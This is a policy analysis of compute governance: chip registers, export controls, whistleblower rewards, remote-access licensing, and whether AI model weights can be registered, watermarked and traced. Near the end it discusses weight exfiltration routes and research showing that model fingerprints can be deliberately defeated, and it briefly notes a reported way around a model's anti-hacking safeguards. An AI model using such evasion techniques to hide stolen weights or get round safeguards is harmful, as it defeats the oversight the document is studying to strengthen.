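A fine for lying in a report works only if officials detect the lie and the company can pay. Losing future supply can be a stronger threat, at least to a company that wants to stay in business. Convergence Analysis suggested that the United States could make foreign companies report transfers by threatening to cut them off from American suppliers, including suppliers of future AI chips.

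Suppose a neocloud expects $100 million in profit over the next few years from chips it has not bought yet. Secretly reselling 500 chips at a markup of $10,000 each would earn it $5 million. If being discovered would end its chip supply, the deal would lose money on average unless the chance of discovery is below 5 percent.

A shell company has no future supply to lose, but a deposit could still deter it because the registry would already have the money. Suppose the buyer pays a deposit of $12,000 per chip and gets it back by showing the working chip at a later inspection or handing in a dead one. A smuggler who makes an extra $10,000 on each chip would lose $2,000 per chip overall, even if nobody finds out where the chips went. The deposit would also discourage owners from reporting smuggled chips as burnt out, since they would have no dead chips to return. Inspectors would need to test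 each chip's key before refunding the deposit, or a smuggler could claim it with replicas.

The drawback of a deposit is its cost to honest buyers. An operator with 10,000 chips would have $120 million tied up, which at 6 percent interest costs $7.2 million a year. The deposit would also have to rise whenever the black-market price did. An insurer could guarantee the money instead, for a fee. Because it would have to pay for missing chips, it would have reason to inspect risky customers and charge them more, or to refuse to cover a newly founded company.

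Governments can also make sellers liable for what their buyers do. This would help most where sellers currently have little reason to ask questions, as with the supplier who accepted a faxed licence. But a seller that is liable only for what it knows may avoid finding out what its buyers do, and the reporting duty in the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act has a version of this problem. Making sellers liable for every diversion, however careful they were, may lead them to refuse small foreign customers altogether or keep quiet when they discover a problem.

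A reasonable compromise would be to reduce the penalty for sellers that checked the buyer against the registry, kept the serial numbers and promptly reported any problem. Sellers would then lose more by hiding a diversion than by reporting it.

### Paying informants

People who work for smugglers often know which reports are false, and a reward gives them a reason to talk. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, staging the replica servers presumably took more people than the three prosecutors charged.

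The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export-control violations. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). People whose original information leads to a fine would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects. For a case the size of Applied Materials' $252 million settlement, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million.

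BIS would have to set up a secure public portal for tips, and a credible tip would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. Informants would get confidentiality, and employers could not sack, demote, threaten or harass them for reporting. Federal employees could not collect rewards for information they found in the course of their duties. Senator Mike Rounds, one of the sponsors, modelled the programme on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

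According to a summary of the House bill as introduced, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, rewards would apply only to collected fines above $1 million, and people who are not US citizens could receive them. Foreign eligibility matters because the warehouse worker who sees a rack leave is probably in Malaysia or Singapore. The protection against retaliation would help that worker less, because an American court may have little power over a Malaysian employer.

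The bigger weakness is that the reward is a share of the money collected. An employee who exposes a large American server maker could become rich, but one who exposes a shell company with no money would get nothing, even if the tip led investigators to 2,000 chips. Congress could fix this by paying a fixed amount for each diverted chip that a tip helps find, though it would need another source of money because the House bill funds rewards from fines.

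Tips would also add to the workload of an office that already struggles to finish its checks. The 60-day rule might force BIS to deal with tips promptly, or it might pull investigators away from better leads.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, wtfvote.us' page tracking the bill. After the Senate vote, the House held the Senate version "at the desk", meaning it had received the bill but not sent it to a committee. The House does not appear to have voted on either version since.

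## What can an accurate register still miss?

The White House said in autumn 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank fellow interviewed for Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Even if a register had listed the correct serial number, owner and address for all of those servers, officials would not have learned from it that Moonshot was using them.

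There are four ways to escape a register whose entries are all true: renting chips, using chips sold before the register opened, keeping each holding too small to report, and using chips that were never part of the scheme.

### Customers who rent

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to data centres abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. On that estimate, renting adds nearly a third to Chinese companies' other capacity (24 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.32). About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. The institute expected rented capacity to reach 31 percent of China's total by the end of 2027, but made that forecast before the United States restricted remote access.

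A register would at least help officials tell renting from smuggling. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States bars exports of those chips to China, so if DePue is right, the companies either used them abroad or used smuggled ones. If inspectors could confirm that every registered Blackwell chip was outside China, renting would be the more likely explanation.

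#### What the November 2026 rule requires

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that the sender knows will rent a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

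The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the score BIS uses to rate chips, added up over all the chips those companies can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into hardware:

| Hardware | Score per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
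| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for a company training large models. It is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share computing work as one pool. The link can be digital, so splitting capacity between buildings does not by itself avoid the rule. Holland & Knight add that the rule covers indirect service. For example, an exporter would need a licence if it had reason to know that a data centre would rent to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

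"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot simply avoid asking. BIS expects exporters to obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

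Operators that start serving covered companies above the threshold after delivery also need a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. According to National Law Review, exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them.

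BIS exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site, if the exporter files a report. Officials could not check for exclusive use with a register of owners and sites, because the same chips could be switched to training a language model without changing owner or site.

Chips inside the United States are also exempt, since nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could therefore rent them from an American data centre without triggering the rule, according to National Law Review's reading.

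#### Can BIS enforce it?

The information BIS wants starts with renters, who tell the data centre who owns them. The data centre sends records of its checks to the exporter, which keeps them in case BIS asks. A renter who hides a Chinese parent can therefore make every later record wrong without anyone else lying. Fedasiuk welcomed the rule but said that "it is all going to come down to enforcement". He notes that Brazil, one of the five countries that now need licences for most chip shipments, has relatively loose rules on disclosing who runs a company.

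A data centre operator also knows only what it rents to a company, not what that company rents from other operators, so nobody can calculate the company's total. A register could help if operators reported each large renter, its ultimate parent and the computing power it used. Officials could then add up the figures by parent company and ask why a company that claims to train large models appears in nobody's report.

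These would still be self-reports, and the operator earns money from the renter. Payment records or the renter's own announcements about its models might provide independent evidence. BIS could also ask for a sample of contracts when its officers visit to count the chips, at little extra cost.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal basis is less certain than the text suggests. In January 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider does not ship anything to the customer. Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers had reached a similar conclusion in the mid-2000s.

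The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle whether BIS has authority over cloud computing. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill because it would secure that authority, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS itself had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill has not passed, and BIS now says that existing law is enough.

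BIS argues that it controls the chips, which remain subject to US rules abroad, and that switching them from a permitted use to a forbidden one counts as a transfer within the country. That seems reasonable for an operator who takes on a Chinese customer next year, but it is less convincing for one who has had the same customer since 2024, because the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that makes such a licence necessary.

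The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. An office that did not write a rule may not prioritize enforcing it.

For new shipments, a more reliable option is for BIS to put conditions on export licences, as it already does for H200 sales to China. If it made regular reports on renters a condition of licences for Malaysia or Thailand, the duty to report would apply whether or not renting out a chip counts as a transfer. But the condition would not cover American-owned data centres there, which can usually receive chips without a licence.

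### Chips sold before the register opened

A new register would miss the large stock of AI chips already sold. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold by then had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the total only doubled during 2026, a register that opened in January 2027 would start out missing about 30 million H100-equivalents. If it kept growing 3.3-fold, the register would miss about 50 million. The number of physical chips would be lower, because a newer chip such as the B300 counts as more than three H100s.

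The unregistered share would fall quickly as long as makers registered all new chips:

unregistered share after *t* years = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^t

| Years after opening | Stock doubles each year | Stock grows 3.3-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3% |

The formula assumes that no old chips fail, so the real shares would be slightly lower. The shares also depend on the boom continuing. If growth slowed to 30 percent a year, old chips would still make up 46 percent of the stock after three years.

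A falling share is reassuring for anyone who wants to know where most of the world's computing power is, but less so for enforcement, because the old chips still exist. If the opening stock were 40 million H100-equivalents and smugglers held 1 percent of it, they would have 400,000, close to ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, but they can run models for years after they stop being economical for training new ones.

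#### Three ways to register old chips

An amnesty would let owners register their chips by a deadline without being punished for earlier gaps in their records. Large cloud companies already have inventories and could probably comply within weeks. Chip makers and server assemblers could give officials their sales lists, which officials could compare with the register to see who ought to have registered but hasn't. After the deadline, an unregistered chip would be suspicious in itself.

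It is hard to decide how much an amnesty for unregistered chips should cover. If it covers only missing paperwork, an owner who bought from a smuggler has no reason to come forward, but if it also covers smuggling, people who broke the law get to keep the chips.

Without an amnesty, a company that discloses its own violations can still face a large fine. The German engineering company Bosch reported itself for sending about $72 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei without licences, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, a quarter of the legal maximum. On fines alone, a company offered the same deal would save money by confessing only if it thought it had more than a 25 percent chance of being caught and fined the maximum. A small reseller might well guess that its risk was lower than that.

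**Registration at resale** would be less work for owners, who would do nothing until they sold, but it would be slow. If 10 percent of the remaining unregistered chips changed hands each year, about 27 percent of the chips unregistered at the start would be in the register after three years. Chips that a company kept until they wore out would never be registered. The rule would work better if buyers had their own reason to insist on registration, for instance if the maker refused to honour the warranty on an unregistered chip.

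**Registration at servicing** would use the maker's repair desk as the checkpoint. The maker can test the chip's identity, and an owner who wants a replacement has to send the old one in. But too few chips break for this method to register most of the existing stock. At the American supercomputing centre where technicians replaced 0.45 percent of chips a year, it would register only 1.3 percent of the old stock in three years. Even at the 5 percent failure rate Fist and Grunewald estimated, it would register about 14 percent. Makers could reach more chips by requiring registration before a software update, although owners who wanted to avoid registration could stay on the old version.

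Of these measures, only an amnesty could cover most of the stock within a year, so it probably has to come first. Resale and servicing rules would then catch some of the owners who ignored it. None of these measures is likely to reach a smuggled server in Shanghai, whose owner can get it repaired locally and would gain nothing by registering it with a foreign government.

### Holdings below the threshold

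Most schemes set a minimum size so that a university, for example, doesn't have to register a single graphics card. What a scheme measures matters as much as where it sets the minimum. A register of large sites lists buildings with more than a certain amount of computing power, while a register of chips lists each chip, whatever building it is in.

Suppose factories have made 10 million chips and large sites declare 7 million. With a register of sites, officials know that the other 3 million are somewhere else, but they can't tell whether thousands of small laboratories own them or one company does, because sites below the threshold don't have to report. A register of chips would list an owner for each of the 3 million, so a simple search would find anyone who had many of them in small buildings.

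*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) found that a developer could spread a large training run over sites that each fall below a reporting threshold. Its author regards chip tracking as a strong countermeasure. That seems right, because using more sites does not reduce the number of chips the developer has to obtain. Tracking would be weaker if the developer rented the chips, or bought them through companies whose common owner the register did not record.

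The November rule partly addresses this problem by counting linked data centres together. But BIS has to discover the link, which neither a customs form nor a serial number would reveal. Officials would probably need network records or the customer's contracts.

#### Thresholds also go out of date

A threshold set as a number of chips gets looser as chips improve. The CNAS draft would exempt transfers of up to 100 chips in three months. A hundred H100s score about 1.6 million on BIS's scale, and a hundred B300s score 5.4 million, so the same exemption would now allow more than three times as much computing power.

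Measuring data centres by their electricity use has a similar drawback. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, a threshold that is easy to check from outside. But newer chips do more calculations per unit of electricity, so a site that upgrades its chips can do much more computing while staying under 10 megawatts.

The 12-million threshold avoids both problems because it measures processing performance directly, but it does not account for better algorithms, which let developers train a given model with less computing power. BIS could lower the threshold every year or two, but each reduction would bring more small owners into the registry and add paperwork.

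Officials could reduce this burden by separating registration from inspection. Sellers could register every chip at its first sale, so small owners would have to do nothing until they moved, sold or scrapped one. Inspectors could then concentrate on large sites and on owners whose small holdings add up to a large total. The database would grow without requiring many more visits.

### Chips outside the controlled supply chain

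Every calculation so far assumes that makers report their production. Huawei has no reason to report to a US-run register, and most of the chips it makes stay in China, where American inspectors can't count them.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, but that figure is a target rather than actual production. Huawei's earlier output also used dies from TSMC, so it was not a fully separate supply.

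Huawei's 910C has about four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100. If Huawei met its target, it would add around 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be only 1 to 3 percent of the computing power added worldwide, if the total stock grew by 15 million to 35 million H100-equivalents that year. But it would be almost three-quarters of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A register that missed all of Huawei's chips could therefore cover nearly the whole world market and still leave out a large part of what Chinese developers use. Chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers would add to the gap.

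#### How substitution weakens a chokepoint

Buyers who can't get registered chips, or don't want to appear in the register, will look for chips from makers outside it. Their money helps those makers improve their products and build more factories, which makes it easier for the next buyer to switch.

Suppose makers inside the scheme double their yearly output of computing power every year and makers outside it triple theirs, starting from 2 percent of the inside makers' output. After five years the outsiders would produce about 13 percent of all new computing power, and after ten years more than half. If both groups grew at the same rate, the outsiders' share would stay the same. How long the chokepoint lasts therefore depends mostly on how fast outside factories can expand. Their expansion is limited by access to advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which export controls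 also restrict.

Some controls that slow the outside makers also make them harder to observe. The November rule leaves Chinese chip designers with fewer ways to use foreign factories, which should reduce the number of chips they can make. But if a Chinese factory takes over an order from TSMC, the work moves from a company whose records officials can ask for to one outside the register. American officials would then have to estimate production from equipment sales, product teardowns and the number of chips that appear on the market.

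For treaty verification, the remedy is to extend the register to Chinese factories. It could list Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and inspectors could monitor both supply chains. China would have to agree to this, and it has little reason to do so if the register exists only to enforce American export controls.

#### Gaming cards

Ordinary graphics cards are another source of computing power outside the register. Western companies make them, but sell tens of millions a year, which makes them hard to register. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300 on BIS's scale, a third of an H100's score, so a million of them would match roughly 330,000 H100s on paper.

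Gaming cards are a poor replacement for data-centre chips when training large models. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and it lacks the fast links that let data-centre chips work closely together. Gaming cards are more useful for running smaller models, which needs less communication between chips.

Registering every gamer's computer would create a huge database of private addresses and find very few smugglers. A more proportionate rule would require sellers to report bulk orders of powerful cards, and would count purchases by companies with the same owner as one order. It would miss someone who bought a few cards at a time from many shops, but a buyer who needed thousands would have to pay retail prices and hire many people to buy them.

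## Can model weights be registered and traced?

Officials could keep a register of AI models, the companies allowed to hold their weights and the sites where those companies store them, but they could not use it to count stolen copies. A stolen chip is missing from the place where it was installed, but a thief can copy a file of weights without removing the original.

The stock balance therefore fails to detect copying. Suppose a developer stores a model at 12 registered sites, and someone makes a thirteenth copy from one of them and keeps it elsewhere. Inspectors who visit all 12 sites will still find the 12 copies listed in the register.

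Retirements are no easier to check. A chip owner can hand in a dead chip. A company that has deleted its copy of a model can show inspectors an empty disk, but it can't prove that it has no copy on another disk.

Even lawful copies are hard to count. A company that runs a popular model loads the weights onto many servers and switches them on and off as demand changes, so the number of copies in one building can change by the hour. It makes more sense to register storage systems and sites, and to treat everything inside a site as one holding.

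Such a register would still be of some use, but only after someone found a copy of the weights at a company that was not on the list. Officials would then know that the company was not supposed to have it, and they could start by questioning the authorised holders.

### Export classification 4E091

The main legal attempt to control weights was part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It created export classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need a little over three months to perform that many operations. The threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the rule did not affect any existing model.

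A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights from the United States to a server abroad, move them between foreign countries, or pass them to a new holder within a foreign country. Giving a foreign employee access to them inside the United States could also count as an export, but BIS exempted the permanent staff of companies based in the United States or 18 listed allies. BIS would normally have approved licences for those allies and refused them for everyone else. Companies based in the listed countries could also have stored weights in most other countries without a licence, if the data centre met certain security conditions.

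Using a model over the internet was not an export under this rule. A customer in India could send questions to a model in Virginia and receive the answers, because the weights stayed in Virginia.

The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. If a French company had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in France, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to an Indian company. To enforce this, officials would have had to know which chips the company had used, so a chip register would have helped.

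#### Published weights and the moving threshold

The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. BIS gave two main reasons. Published models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and none was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had benefits that BIS thought outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on them.

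A related exemption covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those they could download. This tied the threshold to whatever developers chose to publish.

This made no difference in January 2025, but it might have mattered a lot by the summer of 2026. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights within days. One coding leaderboard is a narrower test than the combination of benchmarks the rule would have used. But if 4E091 had still been in force, the publication of a model so close to the best American ones could have freed many closed models from the licence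 requirement.

#### Duties on cloud companies

When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the cloud company hands over the finished weights. BIS therefore added a warning to its guidance for exporters. It covered cloud companies helping to train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the United States and the listed allies, or for such a company's subsidiary. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights then left illegally, BIS could accuse the cloud company of aiding the violation.

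A dishonest customer would deny that it intends to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company has more reliable evidence, because it knows which customers used enough chips for long enough to train one. A register could record that usage without relying on anyone's stated intentions.

The rule treated chips and weights differently once they were in a data centre. Under the guidelines for approved operators, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, operators had to report twice a year how many advanced chips each site had, including losses, failures and resales. The guidelines restricted where operators could store weights, required storage devices that no other organisation used, and limited how fast data could leave, but they did not require a count of weights. Requiring a count only for chips seems right, because officials can't check a count of files as they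 can a count of chips.

#### What happened to the rule

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but BIS dropped it that month. BIS said the rule had burdened industry, offended countries placed in a second tier and "stifled American innovation" (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*).

Classification 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 remote-access rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS never enforced the classification, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

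Governments still have some control over models, but they exercise it through rules on chips, such as the conditions on H200 sales to China and the November rule on remote access.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Between the abandonment and the formal repeal, the Commerce Department briefly tried to control two models directly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

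Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department exempted certain trusted partners two weeks later and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. They also consider it new that the order treated access over the internet as an export, despite BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

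Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that it is hard to say what has been exported when the weights of leading American models stay in the United States but people all over the world use them. A register of authorised copies would not have helped with this order, because the department was concerned about who could use the models. To check that Anthropic was complying, officials would have needed to know every user's nationality.

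### Where could officials watch for weights?

Weights have chokepoints of their own, but each of them gives a much narrower view than a chip factory does.

| Chokepoint | Who could report | What officials would learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer or cloud company | That a large model exists and who made it | Every later copy |
| Network exit of the data centre | Site operator | Large transfers to other sites | Slow leaks, and disks carried out by hand |
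| Hosting platform | The platform | Which weights people publish there | Private transfers, and use after download |
| Hardware for running the model | Chip owners | Who could run a large model | Which model they run |

The best time to register a model is during its training run, because training needs so much hardware. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company can confirm the developer's report. But that report covers only training, so the registry entry would not show whether anyone later stole the weights.

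#### Limiting the exit

The network exit comes closest to a border crossing. A large model is a big file, and a thief who steals it over a network has to move all of it through the data centre's outgoing connections. If the operator limits the speed of those connections, the theft takes longer:

time to copy = file size ÷ transfer rate

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes. A thief could first shrink it to 0.5 terabytes by rounding each parameter to half a byte, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

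| Outgoing rate | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The guidelines in the AI Diffusion Rule used this reasoning. Operators had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send data, then cap it at that rate and monitor it. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to narrow that interface to a well-defined service, such as answering users' questions, and secure it against extraction. For the 2-terabyte model, this covers interfaces that can send about 1 megabit per second or more.

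A busy service can't run at that speed. If a million people are each receiving text at 200 bytes a second, the data centre is sending out 200 megabytes a second, enough to carry the whole 2-terabyte file in under three hours. A cap on the total would therefore slow the service or fail to stop a thief. The operator also has to make sure that the outgoing data is really text for users, and that no single account receives far more than a person could read. The cap works better on connections that staff use for maintenance and research, which can be much slower.

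The guidelines also applied the six-month test to each interface separately, so ten interfaces that would each take seven months to leak the file could together leak it in three weeks. To protect against this, an operator would have to add up the traffic from all of them.

Network limits can't stop someone from carrying model weights out on a disk. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, so physical security matters as much as network security.

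In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments, and thought companies could not reach that level without help from national security agencies. One of their main recommendations was to gather all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. That would also make a register shorter and easier to check.

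Some laboratories have since adopted parts of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The company explained that because the weights are so large, slowing the rate at which data can leave gives defenders an advantage. It designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to specify how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

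These are commitments that companies make about themselves. A register could provide evidence of weights leaving a site if operators had to log every large transfer and the receiving site had to confirm it, as with a shipment of chips. A 2-terabyte transfer with no matching entry would then warrant an inquiry. The operator would still control the log, though, and a company that had just lost control of its most valuable file might be reluctant to report it.

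#### Platforms and hardware

Many developers publish weights on a hosting platform, chiefly Hugging Face. The platform could compare each upload with a list of registered closed models and block any match. This should work against a careless leaker, but a government that has stolen weights for its own use would have no reason to upload them.

Hardware is the last chokepoint, since weights are useless without chips to run them. The 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to hold it. But the version rounded to half a byte per number fits on seven, so an ordinary server with eight chips could run it. A chip register with a threshold of 100 chips, like the one in the CNAS draft, would not cover that server.

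The hardware limit is more useful against large-scale deployment. Offering a stolen model to millions of people, or running a hundred thousand copies of it as automated workers, would take thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues' argument for governing chips instead of weights is therefore strongest for uses that need a lot of computing power and weakest for uses that need only one copy, such as helping someone design a weapon.

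### How to recognise a copy

Suppose officials do obtain a suspicious file. They have three ways to tell whether it came from a registered model.

A **cryptographic hash** is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and nobody can realistically produce a different file that matches it. Changing one of a model's trillion numbers gives a completely different hash. A register could therefore use hashes to confirm that an authorised holder has the right version, but a thief could escape detection by rounding the numbers or training the model for a few more minutes.

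A **watermark** is a mark that the developer puts in a model on purpose. For instance, the developer might train the model to give an odd but harmless answer to a secret question, then ask that question to any service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

A **fingerprint** uses traits the model already has, such as patterns in its weights or answers. It requires no preparation, so it also works for models released years ago.

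#### Marking each holder's copy

Watermarks could show whose copy of a model's weights was leaked, which a plain list of holders can't. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta had a list of the recipients. If each recipient's copy had carried a different mark, Meta could have tested the leaked file to see whose it was.

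The number of marks a model could carry used to limit tracing. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. That is about 100 times as many as earlier methods managed, and it did not make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The paper calls these pairs fingerprints, although they are added deliberately. They persisted after further training on standard instruction data.

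With that many pairs, a developer could give each authorised holder its own combination and still keep plenty in reserve. The developer needs the reserve because asking a question partly gives it away, and a thief who has seen a question can train the model to answer it normally.

#### Testing whether two models are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, examines how to tell whether two sets of weights had the same starting point, which is close to what a registry office would need to know. Training begins with random numbers, so two models trained separately should have unrelated patterns in their weights even if they learned from the same data. A copy keeps traces of the original's starting point.

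"Independence Tests for Language Models" describes a way to tell from two models' weights whether they were trained independently. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 models with published weights (210 pairs in all). It still worked when one of the models had gone through much further training. A second version works even if someone copies a model and then rearranges its weights or changes its structure. That version also showed which parts of a small Llama model its developers had taken from a larger one.

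At least in its first version, the test has an unusually clear false positive rate. It gives the probability that two unrelated models would look this similar by chance, so officials can choose what rate of false matches to accept. They should choose carefully, because false matches add up when a file is compared with many models. If they compared one suspicious file with 1,000 registered models and accepted anything below 1 percent, they would expect about ten false matches. With a limit of one in a million, they would expect one false match in every 1,000 such searches.

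This is strong evidence if an inspector has both files. In most thefts, the inspector would have only one, because the thief keeps the other on a private server.

#### Identifying a model from its answers

Officials who can send questions to a service but cannot see its weights have to identify the model from its answers. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that eight carefully chosen questions were enough to distinguish among 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy.

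An error rate of up to 5 percent is fine for choosing whom to investigate but poor for accusing anyone, since a survey of 1,000 honest services could misidentify as many as 50. The method also identifies only the model version, so an authorised copy and a stolen one would give the same result. Officials would then need the register to see whether the company running the service is a listed holder.

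In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues examined ten recent methods for identifying models from their answers, and found that someone running a stolen model could defeat all ten while keeping it useful to customers. The methods had mostly survived ordinary further training, which their inventors had tested, but they did not survive a deliberate effort to hide the model's origin.

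A match is therefore much better evidence than a failure to match. Registry officials who found a secret watermark in a company's model would have good grounds to ask where the model came from, but if they found none, they could not conclude that it was the company's own work.

### Registers of models

Several governments have required developers to register or report models, though not to track copies.

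President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closest to creating a register of weights. It required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, who owned and possessed the resulting weights, and how they protected those weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks. Officials learn from the notification that a model exists and who is responsible for it, but not which data centres have the weights.

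China requires companies to register generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore see which company offers which model. A laboratory that uses a model only internally does not have to register it under these rules.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries to which developers would report a model's size, its architecture, the computing power and data used to train it, and its safety test results. The registries would mainly give governments basic information about the AI industry, and the paper compares AI with other industries where governments already have such information.

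A register of weights could build on any of these by adding four fields: the hash of each version, the authorised holders, the approved storage sites, and the test for the model's watermark. The watermark test would have to stay secret. The extra work would be small, since there are far fewer large models than chips. A developer with three models at each of 20 sites would have 60 holdings to keep up to date, whereas the chips at one of those sites might need 10,000 entries.

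Keeping the list current would be hard because developers update their models often. If every small update needed a new hash at every site, the 60 holdings could produce hundreds of changes a year. A reasonable rule would have developers register major versions individually and report minor ones in batches.

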